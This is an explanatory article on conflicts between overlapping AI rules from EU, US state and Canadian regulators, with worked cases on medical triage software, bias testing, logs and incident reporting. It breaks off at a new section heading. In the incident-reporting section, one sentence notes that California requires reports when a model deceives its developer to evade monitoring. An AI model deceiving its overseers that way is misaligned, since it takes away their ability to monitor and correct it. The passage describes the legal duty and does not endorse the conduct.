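# Handling conflicts between overlapping AI safety rules from multiple regulators

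## Who makes AI rules and what counts as a conflict

Legislatures, product regulators, privacy authorities, state and provincial governments and technical standards bodies all make rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and one AI system is often subject to rules from several of them at once. An overlap exists whenever two or more rules or regulators cover the same system or conduct, whether or not they disagree. It may have no effect on a company, require a second set of paperwork or, in the worst case, leave the company no lawful way to sell its product. People use "conflict" loosely for all of these, so it is hard to tell how serious a complaint about conflicting rules is.

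AI rules overlap because different laws apply to different features of the same system. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. According to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which laws apply to an agent depends on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants falls under the EU's AI law because hiring is on that law's list of sensitive uses, and under data protection law because it handles personal data. The paper lists eight other areas of EU legislation that can apply alongside the AI law.

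### The rule-makers

A horizontal law covers a technology or an issue in every sector. The best-known one for AI is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and grades systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk AI is allowed but faces the strictest requirements. It includes software that sorts CVs and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have almost no duties.

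A sector law covers one industry or product type. For medical devices, the EU has the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices under a 1938 statute that Congress has amended many times. Both regimes cover software with a medical purpose, whatever technique it uses, so they applied to AI without new legislation.

Data protection law applies to systems that handle information about identifiable people. National data protection authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies both when a developer trains an AI system on such information and when a customer uses the system.

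States and provinces also write AI laws. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 and drops the duty on developers and users to take care against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Canada has no AI law that applies across sectors. A federal bill died in January 2025, and in June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not introduce a successor. An organisation that operates nationally faces five separate regimes, according to Etemad's *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for complying with the Canadian rules. For example, Quebec regulates automated decisions that use personal information, while Ontario and Manitoba have statutes on AI in the public sector.

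Laws are binding, but most of what standards bodies publish is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, but no general law requires certification.

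European standards are voluntary but have legal effect. Two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to conform to the law. A company that doesn't use the standard must prove conformity some other way. The standards for the AI Act are late. Nannini and colleagues reported that by early 2026 only one of the seven main drafts, on quality management, had been through public enquiry. Lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk requirements through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

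Foreign law is the last source of rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a Texas developer with one EU customer must follow both US and EU law.

Legal force and application dates both help determine whether rules conflict. A company that cannot follow both a voluntary framework and a statute can drop the framework. A law that has passed but does not yet apply cannot force anyone to break another law. The AI Act's high-risk chapter does not yet apply, and neither did the AI provisions of Ontario's statute in July 2026, when the regulations they needed were still pending.

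### Contradiction, divergence, duplication and gap

Two rules contradict each other when a company cannot comply with both. They diverge when a company can comply with both but they set different requirements for a similar purpose, as when two laws require different notices to tell patients about AI. They duplicate each other when they require much the same thing, so the company does or documents the work twice. A gap is a risk that no rule covers, and lawmakers sometimes create one by removing an overlap.

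Two rules contradict each other if there is no course of conduct that both permit. Otherwise, a company can obey both by choosing conduct that both permit.

- If the intersection is empty, the rules contradict each other. One law requires a company to keep a file for five years, say, and another requires it to destroy the same file after one.
- If P(A) lies inside P(B), rule A is the stricter one and obeying it satisfies both. A driver who keeps to a limit of 30 km/h also keeps to a limit of 50.
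- If the sets share some conduct but neither contains the other, a compliant design exists, though somebody has to find it. One rule might set a minimum size for the print of a warning while another limits the size of the label.

Following only the strictest set of rules, as companies are often told to do, works only when complying with that set also satisfies the others. Etemad lists this approach among the ways Canadian organisations try to cope with overlapping rules, and warns that it can leave them in breach of requirements specific to one jurisdiction. If Quebec is stricter on one point and Ontario on another, neither province has the strictest rules overall.

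The test is informative only if the sets are limited to conduct in which the company still offers its product, because a company can nearly always obey two prohibitions by selling nothing. Checking rules two at a time can also miss conflicts. Suppose a developer could store a system's logs on the device, in the hospital or in its own cloud, and three rules each bar a different one of these options. Any two of the rules leave one option open, but all three together leave none.

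Many AI rules are also vague. The AI Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", and until a court or regulator says how much is sufficient, a developer cannot be sure which designs comply with all the rules at once. Two authorities may even interpret the same requirement differently. The recitals of the EU's 2026 amendment address this risk by calling on the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

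The test does not measure the burden of compliance. Two identical rules permit exactly the same conduct, but a company may still have to file everything twice. Etemad estimates that separate assessments for each Canadian jurisdiction take 12 to 16 weeks and produce three to five disconnected sets of documents. These figures are best treated as rough, because they rely on what organisations report and Etemad's company shares its name with the proposed framework. The test also does not detect gaps, meaning harmful conduct that every rule permits.

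The most serious omission is the case where a company obeys two rules but defeats the purpose of one, which can sometimes happen. The GDPR forbids the processing of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, except on listed grounds. A developer who wants to know whether its system works worse for one ethnic group usually needs to know who belongs to that group. If no law obliges the developer to check, it can obey every rule by not checking. The rules don't contradict each other, but the bias goes unnoticed. To address this, lawmakers added Article 4a in the 2026 amendment. It lets developers and users of AI outside the high-risk category process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect bias, under strict safeguards, but does not oblige them to do so.

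### Software that flags urgent chest X-rays

Suppose a company sells hospitals in the EU and Texas a program that checks chest X-rays as they arrive for signs of an emergency, such as a collapsed lung. When it finds such signs, it alerts a radiologist to read that image sooner.

In the EU, the MDR applies to the software first. Software that informs diagnosis falls in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an outside organisation with official authority to assess products, must check it before sale. That check triggers the AI Act's strict requirements. Guidance from the MDCG (2025), a coordination group of the member states on medical devices, explains that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is itself a medical device and needs a notified body. The AI Act's board endorsed this guidance. High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise the software's device class. The GDPR also applies,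 because X-rays of identifiable patients are health data. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, does not apply because it excludes medical devices.

In the United States, the FDA created a category for this kind of software after Viz.ai applied in 2017. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), such a program alerts named clinicians but does not mark a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue. The agency also identified a risk that an alert may delay the reading of other patients' images. The maker must file a 510(k), a notification showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt certain radiology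 AI from that review. Texas adds duties for the hospital and the doctor.

The AI Act and the MDR largely duplicate each other here. Both require a quality management system, risk management over the product's whole life and detailed technical documentation. The MDCG encourages manufacturers to keep a single technical file and add the AI elements to their existing quality system. The conformity assessment, the check before sale, follows the MDR's procedure. However, the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the AI Act adds requirements such as automatic logs and attention to fundamental rights. A manufacturer that meets the combined requirements satisfies both laws. The MDCG's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the two laws mean together.

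The AI Act and the GDPR come closest to a contradiction. Unlike the developers in the earlier example, the maker of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias. If it can do that only by using patients' ethnicity, and has neither their explicit consent nor another ground under the GDPR, the two laws would leave it no lawful course. Article 4a of the AI Act provides one, under strict conditions. The maker must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Yet a notified body will also expect evidence that the software performs across patient groups. A workable design probably keeps the test results and the recorded reasons for using the data, and deletes the data themselves. This is a partial intersection, in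 which a lawful design exists but a lawyer and an engineer must work together to find it.

The FDA's rule and the AI Act differ on what the program may show the radiologist. The AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output correctly, and a box drawn around the suspect part of the lung would help with that. But the box would move the software from the FDA's triage category to the category for programs that direct a clinician's attention to part of an image, which has its own requirements. The two regulators have similar concerns, as the FDA worries that doctors will treat an alert as a diagnosis and the EU worries that they will misread the output. The AI Act does not require a box, so the company can sell one alerts-only version with careful instructions in both markets, or sell a version with boxes only in Europe.

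Two Texas disclosure rules show how one requirement can fall inside another. A statute of the Texas Legislature (2025) requires a health care provider that uses AI in a patient's care to tell the patient by the date of first service, or in an emergency as soon as reasonably possible. A separate Texas act requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to disclose it. Whether an alert counts as diagnosis is debatable, since the FDA treats triage as something different, but the hospital meets both duties either way if it tells every patient whose care involves AI. The emergency exception matters for this product, which is designed to find emergencies, because without it a hospital might have to delay urgent care to give notice.

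The rules also leave a gap until August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for AI in medical devices begin to apply. Until then, the MDR covers the software but does not explicitly address AI-specific risks. A smaller gap may remain after that date. A hospital that builds the same program for its own use needs no notified body, so by the MDCG's reading the program is not high-risk as a device. The strict requirements then do not apply unless the program's use is on the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

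### Methods of resolution

Lawmakers, courts and regulators have several ways of dealing with such pairs.

- A court can let the more specific rule prevail over the general one, a principle that lawyers call lex specialis.
- In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which is known as preemption.
- Lawmakers can divide products between laws so that each product answers mainly to one of them, as the EU did in 2026 when it moved AI in machinery to the machinery regulation.
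- An equivalence clause can make compliance with one rule count as compliance with another, and a shared technical standard can have much the same effect.
- Regulators can cooperate, by agreeing who takes a case and by taking account of each other's fines for the same conduct.
- When the rules come from different countries, a court can weigh each country's interest in having its own rule obeyed.

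## How often AI rules really contradict each other

Surveys of AI rules report many conflicts, but most are duplication or divergence, and few are contradictions. The surveys' counts are also less exact than they appear, because each survey defined "conflict" differently.

### Three surveys

The broadest survey, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), compares the EU's AI Act with eight other digital laws, including the GDPR, and with the EU's general framework for product rules. The European Parliament's industry committee requested the study, which draws on legal texts and on academic and policy literature. An annex lists 28 points where the laws meet and classifies 17 as overlaps, six as gaps, two as a mixture of overlap and gap, and three as inconsistencies.

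All three inconsistencies involve the GDPR, and none is clearly a contradiction. One concerns "legitimate interests", the legal ground that AI developers most often use to process personal data without consent. A company whose system breaks the AI Act can hardly claim a legitimate interest in running it, so the Act in effect makes the GDPR stricter, but a company can still obey both laws. Another concerns enforcement. The GDPR coordinates cross-border cases through one lead authority, whereas the AI Act divides supervision between national market authorities and the European Commission's AI Office. Two bodies might therefore investigate the same conduct and order different remedies, but whether they do depends on the authorities. The third, on testing for bias with sensitive data, comes closest to a contradiction.

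The labels can also be misleading. Graux and colleagues use "gap" for the case of a person who asks a company to delete data that it must keep as evidence, which looks more like a contradiction than most of what they call inconsistent. The entries also differ in importance. One covers risk assessments that many users of high-risk AI will have to write, while another covers an overlap between authorities that they call hypothetical. The study also predates the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act and leaves out most sector laws.

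Law professor Philipp Hacker's *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations* (2024), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, did cover sector laws. It compared the Act with the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the rules for finance, healthcare and cars. The study looked for tensions and synergies, which is a much broader category than contradictions. The foundation's summary, *Implementation of the AI Act*, lists five main findings but doesn't give a total number of contradictions. Only the healthcare finding mentions contradictory requirements, and it doesn't name any two rules that clash. The chest X-ray software described earlier suggests a milder problem, because the AI Act and the medical device rules mostly duplicate each other there. In finance, the summary reports that banks' existing rules on internal organisation are enough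 to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements, provided that the banks follow EU guidelines. Hacker's main complaint, quoted in heise online's *AI regulation*, is that the Act is "insufficiently coordinated" with other laws, which fits wasted effort better than requirements that are impossible to meet together.

A follow-up study, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society groups. Participants complained of several layers of regulation, redundant paperwork, conflicting definitions and poor coordination between authorities. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work. The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the study is good evidence that these complaints exist but poor evidence of how common each one is.

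The Canadian survey does give a count of conflicts. Etemad extracted 127 requirements from federal rules and those of Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, recorded who must do what under each, and compared them. Twenty-three overlapped, such as the duty to tell people that an organisation uses AI. Only two pairs were potential conflicts:

- Federal rules for high-impact systems call for peer review, which suggests outside experts, while Ontario emphasises internal governance. Etemad's solution is to do both.
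- Quebec's duties apply to every automated decision that uses personal information, while federal duties are light for low-impact systems. Etemad's solution is to follow the stricter rule.

Two rules don't contradict each other if a company can comply by doing both things or by following the stricter rule. By this test, the Canadian count of contradictions is zero.

That zero deserves only modest trust. The federal directive binds federal institutions, Ontario's act binds provincial public bodies and Quebec's law binds private companies, so the paired rules seldom apply to the same organisation. British Columbia's entries are unenforceable principles. Etemad also counts 47 federal requirements, but the breakdown by subject adds up to 57.

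Etemad also describes four types of conflict that the count of two leaves out. One is between bias testing and privacy, and another is between definitions of fairness. For example, if two groups differ in how often their members actually qualify for a loan, no realistic system can be fair to both by all the usual statistical measures at once, and regulators don't specify which measure to use. This problem would exist even under a single regulator. Etemad attributes the low count partly to provincial AI regulation being new, so the count could rise as provinces write more rules.

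### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so Article 9 has never applied to testing whether hiring software treats women and older applicants fairly. The difficulty arises when a company tests for bias based on ethnicity, disability or another listed trait.

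The original AI Act required the makers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and its Article 10(5) allowed them to process special categories of data to do so. It was unclear whether that permission was enough under the GDPR. Graux and colleagues thought that it was not a legal basis by itself, which left companies under pressure to use sensitive data and unsure whether they lawfully could. But the preamble to the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the old provision as a legal basis.

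The amendment removes most of the doubt. It replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, and its preamble calls detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest". That phrase comes from a GDPR exception that allows EU or national law to authorise the use of sensitive data for such an interest. Article 4a therefore uses this exception instead of overriding the GDPR, and the rest of the GDPR continues to apply. Article 4a sets six conditions, four of which the X-ray example covered: other data would not do the job, access is restricted, no other party receives the data, and the company deletes them after correcting the bias. The fifth requires technical limits on re-use of the data and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The sixth requires the company to explain in its GDPR records why it needed sensitive data.

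Only the makers of high-risk systems could rely on the old provision. Article 4a extends this to organisations that use those systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems and models. For them, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension answers Hacker's objection, repeated by Graux and colleagues, that the old text left out generative AI. Under the preamble, Article 4a should apply before the high-risk requirements, so that makers can start testing before December 2027.

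Some practical problems remain. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, though a contractor working strictly on the company's behalf might not count as another party. A company that retrains its system every few months may have to delete the data after each correction and collect it again.

A company that is allowed to use data for bias testing may also not have any. Etemad suggests asking people to volunteer their details and combining the answers with synthetic data, proxies such as language, and outside audits of de-identified records. In an invented example of software that sorts visa applications, 23% of applicants volunteer. At a real response rate like that, the people who answered might not resemble those who didn't. These problems limit how good a bias test can be, but they no longer force a company to choose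 between two laws.

### Logs and limits on storage

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. The GDPR requires a company to delete personal data it no longer needs and gives people a right to request erasure. The logs of a hiring program may well contain applicants' names and answers. Graux and colleagues conclude that companies are "bound to honour requests they cannot technically fulfil" while also having to preserve evidence.

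Exceptions in the GDPR and the AI Act remove most of the conflict over how long to keep logs. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data for as long as it needs them, and a legal duty to keep logs for six months creates such a need. The right to erasure does not cover data that EU or national law requires the company to keep. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. A company can normally comply with both laws by keeping the logs for six months and then deleting them, unless it has a specific reason to hold them longer. The GDPR's exception does not cover duties under non-EU law, so an American court order to preserve chat records can create a real contradiction.

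Good design makes compliance easier. A log can contain a code that points to an applicant's file instead of the file's contents, so the company can erase the file and keep the log. Makers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, which is a good reason to leave personal data out of it. The Data Act gives customers the right to move to another cloud provider. Graux and colleagues warn that such a move can break the continuous trail of records that the AI Act expects, so the customer has to transfer the logs too.

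Personal data that a model has absorbed in training are a harder case. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and traces of one person's data can be spread across them. The person can still request erasure, but developers have no reliable way to carry it out short of retraining the model. This is a conflict between one law and the current state of the technology, because no rule in the AI Act obliges a developer to keep that person's data in the weights. It would remain even if lawmakers repealed every logging duty.

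### Two impact assessments for one system

The GDPR requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems.

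Graux and colleagues give the example of a public authority that buys recruitment software. The authority must write both assessments, which will share much of the same content. It must also send the results of the second to a market surveillance authority, which is usually a different body from the data protection authority. A private manufacturer using the same software would normally need only the data protection assessment.

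The two laws also use the term "high risk" differently. Under the GDPR, it depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be in a particular case, while under the AI Act it is a legal category based on a system's type or use. The same system can therefore be high-risk under one law and not under the other. CEPS (2022), a Brussels think tank that compared the draft AI Act with 14 EU laws, asked whether the AI Act's label should automatically trigger a data protection assessment. According to Graux and colleagues, the final Act left the question open. They also found it unclear when a user must redo its assessments after the maker updates the software, a change the user may not fully see or understand.

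An organisation can still comply with both laws. The July 2026 amendment cuts some of the duplicated work by letting organisations cite or copy the relevant parts of their data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire template that allows for this. The fundamental rights assessment is still required because it covers rights that the data protection assessment may treat only lightly, such as access to public services. Graux and colleagues caution that merging the two regimes completely could weaken the distinct protection that each provides.

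### Incident reports from frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face three sets of rules on reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for its signatories. The table gives the main deadlines as adopted.

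| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
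| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A report that meets the shortest deadline also meets the others, but no single set of rules always has the shortest one. If a model contributes to a power grid failure, the EU code's two-day deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours. If somebody steals a model's weights and New York's act covers the theft, its 72 hours are shorter than the code's five days. California's 24-hour deadline is the shortest when lives are in immediate danger. The deadlines also start running at different moments, so a developer that waits until it has formally determined that an incident occurred may already be late in Europe. The safest policy is to report within 24 hours of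 first seriously suspecting an incident.

An incident report written after a day will contain less than one written after two weeks. Graux and colleagues noticed the same trade-off between speed and detail when comparing the AI Act with NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential services that has tighter reporting deadlines. The cybersecurity authorities may hear of an incident sooner but receive a less complete account than the AI authorities.

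A developer that reports everything within a day must still work out which incidents each set of rules covers. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so some models fall under the EU rules alone. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it results in death or injury, whereas under the EU code a serious security breach must be reported even if it harms no one. Conversely, California requires a report, even if no one is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The EU code's deadlines are tied to actual harm or a security breach, so the same event might not require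 a report there.

The contents of the reports differ as well. A California report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Signatories to the EU code report much more, including the chain of events, the causes and the corrective measures. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California's law allows its emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but has no such provision for reports to the EU. A developer can put the same core facts in every report but must still file each one separately.

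### Which conflicts dominate

Duplication and divergence are by far the most common conflicts in these surveys and cases. *Interplay of the EU AI Act and GDPR*, a table by the law firm Osborne Clarke, supports this. It matches the AI Act's key duties for high-risk systems with related duties under the GDPR, so that companies can reuse existing processes. Companies can also lawfully do the work twice, though this may be expensive.

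In the cases that come closest to contradiction, one rule requires a company to collect, keep or publish information and another restricts the same information. Bias testing and logging fit this pattern, as does another conflict on Etemad's list, between transparency and security. If a government published exactly how its software sorts visa applications, fraudsters could use the details to get past it. Etemad proposes publishing the system's purpose and overall statistics but withholding the scoring method. Rules that only add safeguards seldom conflict in this way, because a company can nearly always add another check or document.

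Lawmakers can often foresee such clashes and write an exception, as they did with Article 4a and the six-month rule for logs. Contradictions that arise from enforcement are harder to predict. For example, a data protection authority might order a company to delete a dataset that a market surveillance authority wants it to preserve. The surveys could not have counted such cases under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because no authority can enforce those until December 2027.

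## Letting the more specific rule prevail

Lex specialis, the preference for the more specific rule, goes back at least to the Roman jurist Papinian. The name comes from a Latin maxim meaning that special law departs from general law.

*Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a report by the International Law Commission, is the fullest modern treatment of the maxim that the more specific rule prevails. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that also prepared the main treaty on how treaties work. Fragmentation occurs when authority over one issue is spread across several lawmakers. It is severe in international law, which has no parliament to decide whether a trade treaty outranks an environmental one. The report's 42 conclusions concern treaties and are not binding. EU and American courts have their own versions of the maxim, but the reasoning is much the same.

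### How the maxim works

Before applying the maxim, courts try to read the two rules as compatible, which the International Law Commission treats as a generally accepted principle. Christopher Borgen, a legal scholar quoted in the study behind the conclusions, writes that this approach "may resolve apparent conflicts; it cannot resolve genuine conflicts". If no compatible reading is available, courts apply the maxim in four steps.

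1. Both rules must apply to the facts and deal with the same matter. A rule on storing logs and a rule on warning labels may apply to one product, but neither is an exception to the other.
2. The rules must conflict. If one merely helps to explain the other, a court applies them together. It has to choose only if they lead to incompatible decisions.
3. One rule must be more specific. In the clearest case, every situation it covers also falls under the general rule. A speed limit for streets with schools is more specific than a town's general limit, because every such street is also a street in the town.
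4. The court applies the specific rule, and the general rule survives in the background. It stays valid, guides the reading of the specific rule and applies in full to whatever the specific rule leaves out.

The International Court of Justice gave an example of the last step in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, even in war, but whether a particular killing in battle is arbitrary depends on the law of armed conflict, which is more specific.

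Lawyers disagree about how directly two rules must conflict before the maxim applies. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), ruling on Guatemala's investigation of Mexican cement imports, held that a special procedural rule prevails only if following one rule would mean breaking the other. Few pairs of AI rules conflict that directly. The International Law Commission took a wider view, under which a special rule can also clarify, update or modify a general one. On the strict view, a company that already follows a sector law must nearly always follow the AI law too, while on the wider view it can argue that the sector law replaces the AI law wherever both address a topic.

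The usual reason for preferring the specific rule is that its drafters had the situation in mind, so it tends to fit better and to reflect what they wanted. This preference is only a presumption, and the report lists grounds for keeping the general rule: the specific one might frustrate the general rule's purpose, upset its balance of rights and obligations, or harm third parties who benefit from it. Harm to third parties matters most for AI, because the people AI laws protect, such as patients and job applicants, seldom take part in disputes over which law applies.

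The report also covers special regimes that fail, for instance because their institutions do not do their job or their members persistently break the rules. The general law then applies again. By analogy, sector rules would be a poor reason to exempt products from a general AI law if the sector regulator never examined the AI in them, though no EU court has adopted this test.

### Higher law and later law

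Two companion maxims rank rules by their source and their date. Higher law prevails over lower law, and later law over earlier law.

A higher-ranking rule normally prevails over a lower-ranking one, however specific or recent the lower one is. For example, a delegated act, which is a binding rule the European Commission adopts under powers given by an EU law, cannot contradict that law. Choosing between an older specific law and a newer general one is harder. Traditionally, the specific law stays in place unless lawmakers clearly meant to replace it, because whoever wrote the general law probably didn't think about every existing exception. Reiertsen (2007) argued that lawyers should always try specificity before date, but the International Law Commission declined to set a fixed order and left the choice to the context.

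The International Law Commission found that which treaty came later matters most when the treaties have linked institutions or similar aims. Between treaties in different fields, the later date creates no presumption of priority, and states should try to accommodate both. This makes sense, because negotiators who sign a new trade agreement are updating trade law and may not have considered its effect on environmental law.

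The two companion maxims, that newer law prevails over older law and higher law over lower law, help little with AI rules in Europe. The AI Act, the MDR and the GDPR are all regulations of the European Parliament and the Council, so they have the same rank. The AI Act is the newest of the three, but lawmakers have amended both it and the MDR since adopting them, and it would be odd if priority shifted with each amendment. Higher law has some influence on disputes about personal data, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above all three regulations, protects such data. A court would therefore hesitate to let the AI Act override the GDPR.

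### Two kinds of specific law

The AI Act covers AI in fields such as hiring, policing and medicine, while the MDR covers medical devices, including syringes, hip implants and diagnostic software. The chest X-ray software described earlier falls under both. Neither law's scope is contained in the other's. The AI Act is more specific about the technology and the MDR about the product, so the maxim does not settle which prevails.

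Suppose the maker of that software plans to retrain it every year on new images, and describes the updates in its original conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, a change planned in that assessment is not a "substantial modification", so it does not trigger a new assessment. The MDR's rules on changes apply to all devices, and can require approval from the notified body, the outside assessor, for a change that could affect safety or performance. Does the yearly update need that approval?

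- Both rules deal with the same matter, which is when an approved product needs another check.
- They conflict only on the wider view. The AI Act does not forbid a second check, so a maker that asks for approval satisfies both laws.
- The maker can argue that the AI Act's rule is more specific, because lawmakers wrote it for software that changes after sale. The notified body can reply that the MDR's rule is more specific, because it concerns products that can injure patients. Both arguments are correct.

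A court would probably avoid ranking the laws by reading the AI Act's exemption as covering only the AI Act's own procedure, which would leave the MDR's requirement intact. The company would lose some time but could still proceed lawfully. If the two laws truly contradicted each other, the court would have to rely on their purposes. That choice would be difficult because setting aside the AI Act would remove its requirements on logs and fundamental rights, while setting aside the MDR would remove its requirements on clinical evidence.

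A court could compare individual provisions instead of whole laws. The AI Act could then govern training data and the MDR clinical evidence, since each regulates that subject in more detail. This is sensible but resolves few conflicts, because the two laws seldom clash on a subject that only one of them regulates closely. Disputes are more likely over subjects that both regulate in detail, such as changes to a device after sale.

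This problem also arises in international law. The International Law Commission distinguished a clash between general law and an exception to it from a clash between two kinds of special law. One example it gave of the second kind was the WTO's 1998 ruling on beef from cattle treated with hormones, in which the Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle, whatever its status in environmental law, had not become binding on the WTO. Another example is a ship carrying oil, whose technical requirements could depend on whether a tribunal sees the voyage as commerce or as an environmental hazard, and neither description is wrong. Similarly, a regulator will tend to find the MDR more specific if it sees the X-ray program as a medical device, and the AI Act more specific if it sees the program as AI.

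### Writing the priority into the law

Lawmakers can avoid the problem by stating in the text how two laws relate. For the AI Act and the MDR, they chose to apply both, through an annex to the AI Act that lists product laws. In other cases, they have decided which law prevails.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires very large companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and chains of business partners. Under Article 1(3), if the directive conflicts with another EU law "pursuing the same objectives and providing for more extensive or more specific obligations", the other law prevails to the extent of the conflict. In February 2026 lawmakers cut back the directive and raised its main threshold for EU companies to more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion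 in turnover, but they left Article 1(3) unchanged.

The clause improves on the maxim because only the directive can give way. It does so on any point where the other law has a more specific or more extensive obligation, so nobody has to decide which law is more specific overall. The clause also doesn't rely on dates, which is fortunate because lawmakers adopted the directive and the AI Act on the same day, 13 June 2024.

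Its conditions still leave room for argument. In *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, BIICL, a London legal research institute, considers hiring software that harms workers' rights. A company subject to both laws might claim that meeting the AI Act's risk management requirements also satisfies the directive. But the directive requires companies to consult the people affected, including workers and their representatives, and the AI Act has no equivalent duty. BIICL says the directive should arguably prevail on this point, and asks the European Commission to clarify which law is more specific.

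Under Article 1(3), the other law prevails only where the two conflict, and a duty to consult workers does not conflict with a law that does not mention consultation. The company must therefore both consult workers and meet the AI Act's requirements. A paragraph added in 2026 supports this reading because it limits the directive's effect on other human rights and employment law to general due diligence duties. It is less clear whether the two laws pursue "the same objectives". Both protect fundamental rights, but the AI Act also aims at product safety and a single market for AI.

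Courts will not test these arguments soon. According to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), a notice from an association of private international lawyers, member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law and will apply most of it from 26 July 2029.

The EU's cybersecurity rules for finance leave less room for dispute. The general directive, NIS2, covers banks along with hospitals, power companies and many others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as DORA, sets rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms on withstanding cyberattacks and computer failures. Lawmakers adopted both on 14 December 2022, so here too the later-law maxim could not have decided between them.

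Article 4 of NIS2 exempts organisations from its requirements on security measures and incident reporting if they must meet equivalent requirements under a sector-specific EU law. On its own, this clause would lead to disputes over whether a given sector law was equivalent. The European Union settled the question for finance in Article 1(2) of DORA, under which DORA "shall be considered a sector-specific Union legal act" for this purpose. A bank therefore follows DORA's rules on security and incident reporting, which financial supervisors enforce, instead of those in NIS2. NIS2 remains in the background, much as the general rule does under the maxim, because national cybersecurity strategies should still include the financial sector.

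A clause that names the law that prevails gives more certainty than one that describes it, but it settles only one pair of laws. DORA's clause does not cover the AI Act, which has its own cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, including the software that banks use to score borrowers. If ten laws can apply to one system, they form 45 pairs, and lawmakers would have to foresee which pairs would cause problems. A descriptive clause like Article 1(3) covers every pair that includes the directive, but someone must decide whether its conditions are met.

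### Two federal statutes in the United States

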